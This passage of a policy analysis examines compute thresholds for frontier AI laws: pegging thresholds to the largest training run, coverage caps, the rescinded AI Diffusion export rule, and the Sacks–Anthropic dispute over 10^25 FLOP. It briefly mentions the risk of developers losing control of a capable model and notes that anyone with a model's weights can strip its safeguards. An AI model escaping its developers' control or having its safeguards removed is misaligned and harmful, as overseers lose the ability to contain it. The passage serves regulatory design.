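A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, limits coverage without a cap on the number of developers. Models of a given size drop out of the rule as the largest run grows. Nobody has to certify that the rule covers too many developers, but the regulator does have to know the size of the largest run. Most of the design's weaknesses come from its dependence on that figure.

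### Ways to write a relative threshold

The simplest version is a peg, which keeps the threshold a set distance below the largest run:

> threshold = L ÷ 10^d

The threshold is set a fixed number of orders of magnitude below the training compute of the largest run. At one order of magnitude below, it is a tenth of the largest run. At half an order it is about a third, and at one and a half it is about 3 per cent. The statute must also specify the period from which the largest run is taken. If that period is the past twelve months, the threshold can fall, which cannot happen if the statute uses the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning, whose forecast also covers relative thresholds, use the largest run to date.

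A rule can instead cover the N largest models, which sets the threshold at the compute of the Nth-largest training run. The number of covered models is then fixed, but it may not match the number near the frontier. If the rule covers ten models and fifteen companies each train one of almost the same size, five of the companies avoid duties that the other ten have.

A percentile rule covers the largest p per cent of a group of models, so its coverage depends on which models are counted. In Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP, the top 10 per cent is 32 models if the group includes all 324, and about 16 if it includes only the 156 notable ones. If developers added a thousand small models to the group of 324, the rule would cover 132 models, even though none of the new ones was large.

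A drafter can also combine a peg with a fixed floor, F:

> threshold = the larger of F and L ÷ 10^d

With F at 10^26 FLOP and d at 1, the floor sets the threshold until the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP, and the peg sets it after that. With no floor and L at 5×10^26 FLOP, the same peg would put the threshold at 5×10^25, half the figure in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Switching to the peg would then at first cover models that those laws leave out.

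### Earlier proposals for a moving line

Researchers have argued since at least 2023 that a legal definition of frontier AI has to change over time, but they disagree on whether it should become broader or narrower. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) calls frontier AI "a dynamic category" and includes an appendix on how a statute might define it. One option is a fixed compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms make models below such a threshold more likely to be dangerous over time, so the paper suggests a formula that would lower it as new models did better on standard benchmarks, much as statutes adjust sums of money for inflation.

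A threshold pegged to the largest training run rises as runs grow, while one that tracks a fixed level of capability falls as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and halved every nine months would be about 1.6×10^25 after two years. A pegged threshold that started at the same point and grew by a factor of 4.1 each year, the growth rate in Kumar and Manning's forecast, would be about 1.7×10^27, roughly a hundred times higher. The choice between them depends on whether risk follows a model's distance from the frontier or a fixed level of capability.

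The appendix's second option would exempt any model that a regulator could expect to perform worse than the most capable model already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. This threshold would rise as regulators cleared more models, but only after someone had tested them. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a regulator could reliably predict which new models would outperform a cleared one, since a developer might use less compute but a better algorithm. They don't firmly recommend any of the appendix's options, and none of the options ties the threshold to the largest training run. The closest the appendix comes is a footnote citing Shevlane and colleagues, who define a frontier model partly by how close its capabilities are to those of the best existing models.

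The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued for relative thresholds more directly in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her judgement that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and performance changes so fast that any fixed number will soon be out of date. She proposed that auditors concentrate on the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. Regulators could rank specialised models separately from general-purpose ones. Hooker expected this to give new safety institutes a predictable number of models to examine each year, but a fixed percentage would do so only if the total number of ranked models stayed stable. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker then worked, also recommends dynamic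 thresholds.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. No enacted law that uses the figure raises it automatically. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the EU has a different kind of relative test. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than those. The test therefore loosens as the frontier advances, but each provider has to make its own case. Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a capability-based definition.

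### Why the number of covered models stays level

Kumar and Manning's median is about fifteen new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. That number stays nearly steady through 2028, as do their medians for two other distances from the largest run. The table lists all three medians with the thresholds that each peg would produce for two sizes of largest run.

| Distance below the largest run | Threshold if L is 5×10^26 FLOP | Threshold if L is 5×10^27 FLOP | Median new models a year, 2025 to 2028 |
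|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.6×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 | 6 to 8 |
| One order of magnitude | 5×10^25 | 5×10^26 | 14 to 16 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 1.6×10^25 | 1.6×10^26 | 20 to 24 |

A simplified version of their calculation shows why the count stays level. Let C be all the compute that developers spend in a year on training released models, and let s be the share that goes to the largest run, so that L = s × C. In 2023, runs within one order of magnitude of the largest took about 90 per cent of the total. If those runs spread evenly over the order of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 0.39 × L. Dividing the compute available by the average size gives the number of models:

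> number of models = (0.9 × C) ÷ (0.39 × s × C) ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

C cancels out of the formula. If developers have four times as much compute and the largest run also grows fourfold, every run near the frontier is four times as big, and the same number of runs uses up the budget. With s at 15 per cent, Minerva's share in 2022, the formula gives about 15 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run. It gives about half as many within half an order of magnitude and about 23 within one and a half. These counts are close to the forecast medians.

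The formula also accounts for uncertainty in the forecast, giving a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The low end corresponds to a largest run that takes about 38 per cent of the year's training compute, close to Gemini Ultra's 37 per cent in 2023, and the high end to a share of under 7 per cent. If more companies began to train at the largest scale, a regulator that hired staff for 15 models a year could have more than twice as many to oversee.

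The count stays level partly because Kumar and Manning assumed that the way compute divides among models of different sizes does not change from year to year. For 2024, they set the largest run at the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the count was higher. A peg keeps coverage from expanding as computing power grows, but not as more companies compete at the frontier.

These counts cover only new models, and a law must also specify whether older ones stay covered. If a model that was above the threshold on release keeps its duties permanently, the median total rises by about 15 models a year, to about 60 over 2025 to 2028. By comparison, the fixed thresholds add 142 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP over the same four years. If duties end when the threshold rises above a model's training compute, the total settles at about twelve, because a frontier model stays within one order of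 magnitude of the largest run for about 20 months and smaller models drop out sooner. This estimate assumes that the largest run grows 4.1 times a year, in line with total compute.

### A tenfold rise in the largest run

If a rule sets its threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run, a largest run of 5×10^26 FLOP puts the threshold at 5×10^25. When the largest run reaches 5×10^27, the threshold rises to 5×10^26, and the rule no longer covers models between the old and new thresholds. A company whose only model took 2×10^26 FLOP had duties before the change and has none afterwards, though its model has not changed. Under California's fixed threshold, the company would still be a frontier developer.

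At 4.1-fold annual growth, the rise takes about 20 months. Companies that did not scale up in that time leave the rule's coverage, and the newest and largest models replace theirs. The regulator then oversees a similar number of models, all of them larger. A rule that follows L drops the older models whether or not they have become any safer.

If L is the largest run to date, the threshold never falls, so a model below it today will stay below it. This gives some certainty to a developer whose run is near the threshold. A company above the threshold cannot be sure when it will stop being covered, because that depends on when a competitor trains a larger model.

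### One run far above the rest

The same tenfold rise can happen in a day. If the largest run is 5×10^26 FLOP and one company announces a model trained with 5×10^27, the threshold jumps to 5×10^26. The rule then covers only the new model and, if the text says "at least" instead of "more than", the previous record holder, whose training compute equals the threshold.

Coverage would take about 20 months to recover. If the other developers kept to their earlier pace, their largest runs would pass the new threshold almost at once, but few models would exceed it at first. On the median projection, the peg would have covered about 24 new models over those 20 months without the outlier, but with it would cover only about twelve, plus the outlier itself. The dozen models left out would all fall below 5×10^26 FLOP, but some could be nearly as large as the previous record holder.

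Kumar and Manning discuss unusually large training runs in an appendix and exclude AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, from their analysis as an outlier. An analyst can do that after looking at a chart, but a self-executing statute can exclude outliers only if its text defines them.

A drafter could instead peg the threshold to the largest run of the third-largest developer. Suppose the three leading companies' largest runs are 5×10^26, 4×10^26 and 3×10^26 FLOP, and the rule sets the threshold at a tenth of the third, or 3×10^25. If the leader then trains a model with 5×10^27 FLOP, the threshold doesn't change. If a newcomer trains that model instead, the third-largest run becomes 4×10^26 and the threshold rises only to 4×10^25. Coverage would collapse only if three companies made such a jump. The drawback is a lower threshold in ordinary times, which brings in more small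 models, though setting it at slightly more than a tenth would offset that.

Limiting how fast the threshold can rise would also help. If it could rise no more than fourfold in a year, an outlier would have about the same effect as a year's normal growth. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait before an increase takes effect would give the regulator time to notice the problem, but an automatic rule would still raise the threshold when the wait ended. A threshold based on rank is the least affected by an outlier, which would displace only one model under a top-50 rule.

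### Training a model to lift the line

A company might train a very large model just to raise the threshold, but this would cost much more than setting off a coverage trigger. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $43 million at the start of 2028, as estimated, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost about $4.3 billion. If the previous record was 5×10^27 FLOP, that run would double a threshold pegged one order of magnitude below the record, from 5×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and release roughly 30 per cent of the covered band. On the same date, four extra models costing $170 million in total could have ended every developer's duties under the illustrative coverage trigger.

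The company would also remain covered, because its new model is the largest in the world and would exceed any threshold pegged to it. It would still have to meet every company-wide duty, such as the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. It would avoid only the transparency reports on its smaller models, and its competitors would benefit most.

That reasoning fails when someone else can take on the duties. Several mid-sized developers could pay one company to train the model. If ten of them split the $4.3 billion, each would pay $430 million, which makes sense only if the duties are very costly. A developer could also place the run with a company in a country where the law does not apply. If the rules on measuring compute allow it, a developer could instead raise the operation count cheaply, for instance by repeating training steps that don't improve the model. A statute can block these last two methods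 by counting only runs that produce a released model from a developer subject to the law, though this would also exclude real frontier models that a company keeps for internal use.

Deliberate manipulation is probably a smaller concern than ordinary competition between leading developers, which raises the threshold in the same way. A laboratory that trains a much larger model because it expects to sell it also exempts the rest of the industry from the rule.

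### A largest run that stops growing

Pegging the threshold to the largest training run assumes that developers improve models mainly by training them with more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three ways to raise capability that add little to a training-compute total. Developers can use more compute when the model answers a question, for example by having it reason at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. They can distil a model by training a smaller one on its outputs. And they can fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of its original training compute. Maldonado makes the same objection for reasoning models, which use much of their compute when they answer queries.

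If developers moved to these methods, the largest new training runs could shrink. Suppose the record is 5×10^27 FLOP and the next generation of models, though more capable, takes 3×10^26 FLOP each. If L is defined as the largest run to date, a threshold one order of magnitude below L stays at 5×10^26 FLOP and covers none of the new models. The rule would then cover only older, weaker models, even though no official had decided to end it.

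If L is the largest run of the past twelve months, the threshold would eventually fall to 3×10^25 FLOP. The rule would again cover the best models, but also many smaller companies that had planned on being exempt. The number of covered models would rise because the largest run would take a smaller share of total compute. By the formula above, a share of 5 per cent would put about 46 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. A floor of 10^26 FLOP would keep the smaller companies exempt and still cover the models at 3×10^26, so a twelve-month window with a floor handles this case better than either definition alone. Even with the floor, the rule would miss the best models once they need less than 10^26 FLOP.

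Legislators could instead change what counts towards a model's compute total. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, according to Maldonado, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording.

### Secret and foreign runs

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a regulator may not know L. If the largest run is secret, the regulator will use the largest one it knows about and set the threshold too low. The rule will then cover more models than its drafters intended, which is the safer mistake for a regulator. An outside estimate of L can also be too high, and the rule will then miss models it should cover.

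If the estimate of L, the largest training run, were off by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's method based on test scores, a threshold set one order of magnitude below L would be off by the same factor, or about a third of an order of magnitude. The rule would then cover about five more or five fewer new models a year. A bad estimate for a model near a fixed threshold affects only that model, but a bad estimate of the largest run moves a pegged threshold for every developer near it. The leading company also has some reason not to disclose the figure, since announcing a record would release its competitors from duties it must still meet.

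A rule pegged to the largest run must either count runs by developers outside the law's reach or exclude them, and neither option works well. If those runs count, a Chinese company with no duties under an American law could raise the American threshold. A foreign model ten times larger than any American one would leave at most one American model covered. A government could also raise the threshold by falsely claiming a record run. If only runs by developers subject to the law count, outsiders cannot move the threshold, but it no longer tracks the global frontier. American developers could then owe duties for models far behind the best in the world.

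Legislators who adopt a peg for safety reasons have more cause to exclude foreign runs, because a larger model trained abroad does not make an American model less risky. But for an export control, what foreigners already have matters most, and the only American rule with a self-adjusting threshold was an export control.

### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion rule. With some exceptions, it required a licence to export advanced chips and the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards.

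The control on weights is an entry in the export list numbered 4E091. It covers models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A first note exempts models whose weights anyone has published (open-weight models), as well as closed models derived from them with limited extra training. A second note makes the threshold move. It exempts any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. Call that number P:

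> threshold = the larger of 10^26 and P

This threshold has a floor, but it is pegged to the most capable public model instead of the largest run. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the effect as "allowing the scale to float upwards". The note adds that P "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the number could rise but not fall.

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and the best published methods could match it with 2×10^26. The threshold P is then 2×10^26, and closed models trained with more than that need an export licence. A year later, new methods can match the same public model with 1.2×10^26 operations, but P stays at 2×10^26. A closed model trained with 1.9×10^26 operations using those methods would probably be more capable than any public model, and its developer could still export it without a licence. The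 Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this gap to give exporters certainty.

The Bureau made the exemption because anyone can download an open-weight model, so an adversary has no incentive to steal the weights of a weaker closed one, and requiring a licence for the closed model would achieve nothing. When the rule came out, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that fixed threshold would have applied at first.

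The explanatory text and the entry do not quite match. The explanation says that closed models "less powerful than" the best open-weight one are exempt. The note counts operations, so a company that trained inefficiently could pass P with a model weaker than the public one and still need a licence. The limit on extra training of a published model is also different, at 2×10^25 operations in the explanation and 2.5×10^25 in the note. Both set the limit at 25 per cent of P if that is higher, in which case the allowance would have grown with the threshold.

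P changed without a new regulation, but exporters needed help to find its current value. A company could classify its own model if the Bureau had published guidance, or if the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published technical opinions. Otherwise it had to ask the Bureau for a classification, and the automatic threshold would then have worked much like a case-by-case decision.

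Pegging the threshold to published models avoids some of the problems of pegging it to the largest run. A secret run cannot affect P, and a foreign open-weight model raises it for a good reason, since adversaries can already use that model. But one very capable public release would permanently raise the threshold for every exporter. A developer could cause this only by publishing its own weights, which makes it an unattractive way to avoid a licence. The rule also partly addressed distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the count had to include the compute spent generating the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the count had to include the compute used to train it as well.

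The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, so no exporter ever had to work out P. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as "now defunct".

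## Should duties shrink as more developers qualify?

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for exempting developers once their number passes a cap, but critics of fixed thresholds have made the four claims it would need. The first is that legislators wrote the duties for a handful of companies that train the largest models. The second is that a rising count means the rule now covers companies outside that group. The third is that those companies trail the leaders, so exempting them would reduce safety only slightly. The fourth is that no official or legislature will exempt them in time unless the statute does it automatically. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, and the third is the hardest to defend.

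### Duties meant for a few companies

Supporters of frontier rules have said that the rules should cover few companies. Anthropic wants to spare startups and smaller developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

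Safety is another reason to concentrate on the leaders. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that dangerous new capabilities would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. It recommended that regulators set a threshold just above the current generation of models, test every model that crosses it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. If the threshold rose slowly, only a few of the largest developers would have to comply, and they could afford the tests.

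This reasoning supports a higher threshold only while the tests find nothing, and that is no longer the case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Kahn reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model, then unreleased, to pose "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. A regulator who followed the 2024 article would not now exempt models this capable, however many companies had built them.

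Anthropic's framework covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and a company that trains such a model creates the risk whether it is the fifth to do so or the fiftieth. Legislators did not base the duties on the small number of companies. A defender of coverage limits can reply that some duties lose value as more companies perform them. For example, the first developer to report that its model can help someone make a pathogen alerts the government to a threat it can prepare for, but the fiftieth such report adds almost no new information.

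Even if fifty developers qualify, each still has to protect its model from theft and block dangerous requests, and it cannot do either well without knowing what the model can do. The rules' original focus on a few companies is therefore a reason to relax duties that mainly serve to warn the government, such as long public risk reports, but not duties on security, safeguards or basic testing.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

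David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has made the best-known case that a fixed threshold covers too many companies. On 17 October 2026, the day after *Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill, he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

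Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. He said the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that compliance costs would weigh more on small developers than on well-resourced laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a September Bloomberg interview, however, he called transparency and audit standards a good idea as long as the auditors were independent of the AI companies, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

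Anthropic favors a compute threshold below the frontier because a higher one may miss dangerous models. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's S.B. 53, it accepted the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Nine months later it proposed 10^25, which would cover more potentially dangerous models. Over roughly the same period it raised its proposed revenue condition, which would exempt more small companies. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested annual revenue of about $100 million as an example, and the 2026 framework uses $500 million of AI revenue.

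Whether the leaked bill would treat companies the same way depends on how closely it follows the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

If the bill has the same money conditions, Sacks is right about the compute threshold but overstates the bill's reach. Under the estimate of $43 million in chip time for a run of 10^26 FLOP in early 2028, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs less than $6 million at the end of 2026. Many startups could pay that, and the price falls each year. But a company that trained such a model would have no duties unless it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development,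 so the money conditions would exclude far more companies than the compute threshold.

These figures are well below the leaders' too. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in August 2026, 130 times the $500 million revenue condition. A company with a hundredth of Anthropic's compute and revenue could therefore have the same duties. The word "eventually" in Sacks's post is fair, since a startup whose AI revenue triples each year can pass $500 million within a few years. By then it would be a large business, though far from the frontier.

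Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" would be plausible only if the law defined model developers broadly. For example, if the law added the compute used to train a downloaded model to that of any further training, an established software company could cross 10^25 FLOP by lightly adapting an open-weight model. Its sales of AI features might already exceed $500 million. Sacks's criticism applies more directly to the EU AI Act, which has a 10^25 FLOP threshold and no revenue condition.

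Sacks would presumably accept a threshold nearer the leading models. California already uses 10^26 FLOP, one order of magnitude below his 10^27. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 32 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 17 pass 10^26. The higher threshold would therefore roughly halve the number of new models covered that year, before any financial condition applied. That is a much smaller reduction than Sacks's factor of 100 suggests.

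### What a rising count can show

The number of models above a threshold can rise because computing has become cheap and companies are training many large but harmless models, or because more companies can now build dangerous ones. A cap on coverage ends or narrows the duties in both cases, even though they are still needed in the second.

Cheaper computing brings more models over a fixed compute threshold, but better algorithms don't, because a model that reaches the same performance with fewer operations stays below it. An interview about California's S.B. 1047, a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, treats the two as having the same effect. Midha, speaking for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that both would soon let much smaller models match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that the threshold would then cover many more models and hurt startups.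 If small models become as capable as today's large ones, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators with large models that have only benign capabilities. Like Kumar and Manning, it would use compute only as a first filter.

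The number of covered developers is good evidence of a regulator's workload but poor evidence of danger. Supporters of a coverage limit can reply that regulators rarely have good test results for every model, but can at least count developers. The count could reasonably prompt a review of the threshold, as long as the review looked at the models themselves.

### Cheaper training and the spread of dangerous capabilities

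Exempting developers behind the frontier is safe only if a model's danger depends on how far it trails the best ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain that the cost of reaching any given performance falls over time, because better hardware provides more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach that performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more performance for the same money. The developers who spend the most can use the performance effect to stay ahead.

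A calculation using growth rates from the sections above shows both effects. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year and algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Suppose that in January 2027 the leading developer uses 10^27 FLOP, costing about $560 million, to train the first model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Matching that model would cost about $52 million in January 2029 and $5 million in January 2031.

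If the leading developer triples its spending each year, its training run in January 2029 will use nearly 100 times as much effective compute as its run two years earlier, counting better chips and algorithms. A developer with $52 million to spend will then be further behind the leader, but able to build the model that caused alarm in 2027. Measured by distance from the frontier, this developer will have become less important, even though its ability to help someone make a weapon will have grown from nothing to what the leader had in 2027.

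Pilz, Heim and Brown draw a recommendation from each effect. They consider it especially important that the largest investors test their models for emerging risks and share what they find, because these developers tend to reach new capabilities first. They also recommend that governments prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, by building defences or slowing the spread of those capabilities. Only the first recommendation is a reason to treat leaders differently, and neither implies that followers can be ignored.

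How much a model's distance from the frontier matters depends on the harm. Better AI models don't make a pathogen less lethal, so the biological risk from a model depends mostly on what that model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a capability threshold, clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, doesn't mention the frontier.

How far a developer trails the frontier matters more in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This doesn't help where nobody installs the fixes, which is why Anthropic recommends replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Automated research, another risk in Anthropic's framework, comes mainly from the leaders, since a laboratory far behind cannot push the frontier forward. For the framework's fourth risk, losing control of a model, both the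 model's capability and its distance behind the frontier matter. A developer can lose control of any sufficiently capable model, but others could use stronger models to detect or contain it.

### Duties that end as the danger spreads

If a model's danger depends partly on its absolute capability, a coverage limit will tend to remove the duties at the worst time, when more developers are becoming able to build a given dangerous model. The number of developers above the threshold rises for much the same reason that this ability spreads.

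Under the median projection, the illustrative clause with a cap of 50 models above 10^26 FLOP ends all duties on 28 August 2028. In the example above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's 2027 training budget can match the dangerous model in December 2028, a little over three months later. Its training run would take about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, so the duties would have applied if they had not lapsed.

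A relative threshold avoids the lapse but may exempt the same developer even sooner, because the compute needed to match the 2027 model falls by a factor of 2.5 a year while the threshold, which is tied to the largest training run, rises by a factor of 4.1. The table shows how long each threshold would cover a new model that is only as capable as the leader's dangerous one.

| Threshold | Time until a matching model falls below it |
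|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | 5 years |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | 2 years 6 months |
| One and a half orders of magnitude below the largest run | 18 months |
| One order of magnitude below the largest run | 12 months |
| Half an order of magnitude below the largest run | 6 months |

The results for the pegged thresholds depend little on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved half as fast, the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run would cover matching models for about 15 months instead of 12, while the fixed thresholds would last twice as long. Distillation could shorten all these periods by cutting the compute a matching model needs.

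Amodei's argument for safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also counts against exempting followers. Amodei writes that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether someone can misuse a model in an attack depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. If any one developer can cause a disaster, adding developers raises the total risk even when each is as careful as before.

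Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to build a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance a year of releasing one without adequate safeguards, that the duties cut this to 1 per cent, and that the chances are independent. With 50 such developers and no duties, the chance of at least one such release in a given year is 64 per cent. Duties on all 50 reduce it to 39 per cent. Duties on only the five leaders reduce it to 62 per cent, so exempting the other 45 loses more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

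If only the five leaders can build a dangerous model, duties on them reduce the risk from about 10 to 5 per cent, and exempting the other developers adds no risk. These percentages are invented, and they matter less than how many of the exempted developers can build a dangerous model. We can't determine that from the number of exempted developers or how far they are behind the leader.

### Replies on defences and added risk

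One reply is that the world will have had time to adapt by the time followers catch up. In the example, the developer with a tenth of the leader's budget arrives about two years later, but that delay helps only if someone uses it to build defences. Anthropic, which recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, warns that the most important investments take years and cannot be made in a crisis. It also concedes that its plans for defending against a loss of control are less developed. Two years may be long enough to patch widely used software but too short to build a national system for detecting new pathogens. A clause that counts models would end the duties once enough models qualified, whether or not the defences were ready.

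Another reply is that a developer behind the frontier adds little risk because more capable models already exist. This argument is strongest when anyone can download a comparable model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described the model's performance as support for Sacks, who wants to address AI risks "in a targeted way". An American rule on closed models no better than a free Chinese one would burden American companies and deny attackers very little.

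A model has to be compared with the best one that an attacker can use without safeguards. A leader's closed model may be more capable, but if it reliably refuses to help with weapons, a weaker model without such protection adds a new danger. The AI Diffusion rule handled this better than a threshold pegged to the largest training run, because it exempted closed models by comparison with published ones. But that rule was an export control, and its concern was theft. A law on safeguards would also have to consider that a closed model is often easier to use than a published one, which an attacker has to run on rented or purchased hardware.

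Exempted developers would also remain liable under ordinary law for harm they caused. Sacks relies mainly on liability. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, and notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that regulation should not weaken liability and that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

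Liability also works least well for the companies a coverage limit would exempt. A court can make a company pay only what it owns, so a startup with $10 million in assets stands to lose no more from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $10 million one. The largest developers, which would keep their duties if the rule narrowed, have much more to lose in court.

The most convincing reply is that developers behind the frontier can be exempt from the heaviest duties without being exempt from all of them. Legislators could keep a fixed threshold for safeguards, security and incident reports, and let the threshold for audits and risk reports rise with the frontier. The fixed threshold has to apply separately, because a minimum built into the rising threshold would only stop it from falling. Developers that fell below the threshold as it rose would still be exempt.

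### Whether anyone would exempt them without an automatic rule

Officials have reasons to leave a threshold where it is. If they raise it and a newly exempt company causes a disaster, they will be blamed, while leaving it alone imposes hundreds of small costs on companies the public has never heard of. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria for coverage at least annually, with input from industry, academia and civil society, but a review can end with no change.

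An agency with too much to read has its own reason to raise the threshold, however, and each newly covered company joins the lobbying for a change. A senior presidential adviser attacked the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill before anyone had introduced the bill in Congress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the official could exempt developers without a vote or a count of how many qualify.

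Rules can also tighten too slowly. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft because it would override many state AI laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. An automatic exemption would make this problem worse, since the law would loosen without a vote. If legislators doubt that officials will act, they could make the review mandatory and require a published decision. This would help companies that are wrongly covered, and also the public when a threshold is too high.

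### Compliance costs and the regulator's workload

Sacks and Anthropic agree that duties should not overburden small developers, but they have argued mostly without figures. Sacks's main complaint is that much of the cost is fixed. A company with one model and a company with ten each need a safety framework, an evaluator and staff to write the reports, so the smaller company spends a larger share of its revenue on them.

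Suppose these tasks cost $5 million a year, an illustrative figure. That is a quarter of revenue for a startup with $20 million, 1 per cent for a company at the $500 million revenue condition, and less than a hundredth of 1 per cent for Anthropic at $65 billion. The revenue condition exempts the startup. A company just past it would pay about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic, so Sacks's point about competition still holds, although 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to decide which companies survive. The duties would have to cost $50 million a year to take a tenth of that company's revenue.

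Kahn accepts that compliance has economies of scale but doubts that this ends competition. He writes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is imperfect because developing frontier models takes so much compute that the business is already concentrated, as Amodei concedes, and an extra fixed cost matters more where there are only a few potential entrants.

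Abolishing compute thresholds would help startups less than critics of the thresholds assume. The 2024 Transformer article points out that without a threshold, a regulator would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, which would cost startups far more and require thousands of evaluations of models that pose no foreseeable risk.

The regulator's workload is a better reason to limit coverage than the law's original purpose. Anthropic's framework would require each covered developer to publish a risk report at least every six months and certify its compliance once a year. Six developers would produce at least 18 documents a year and fifty would produce 150, in addition to the reports on individual models. With the same staff, the agency would read the leading developers' reports less carefully if it had to cover fifty developers, and the leaders' models are the most likely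 to have new capabilities.

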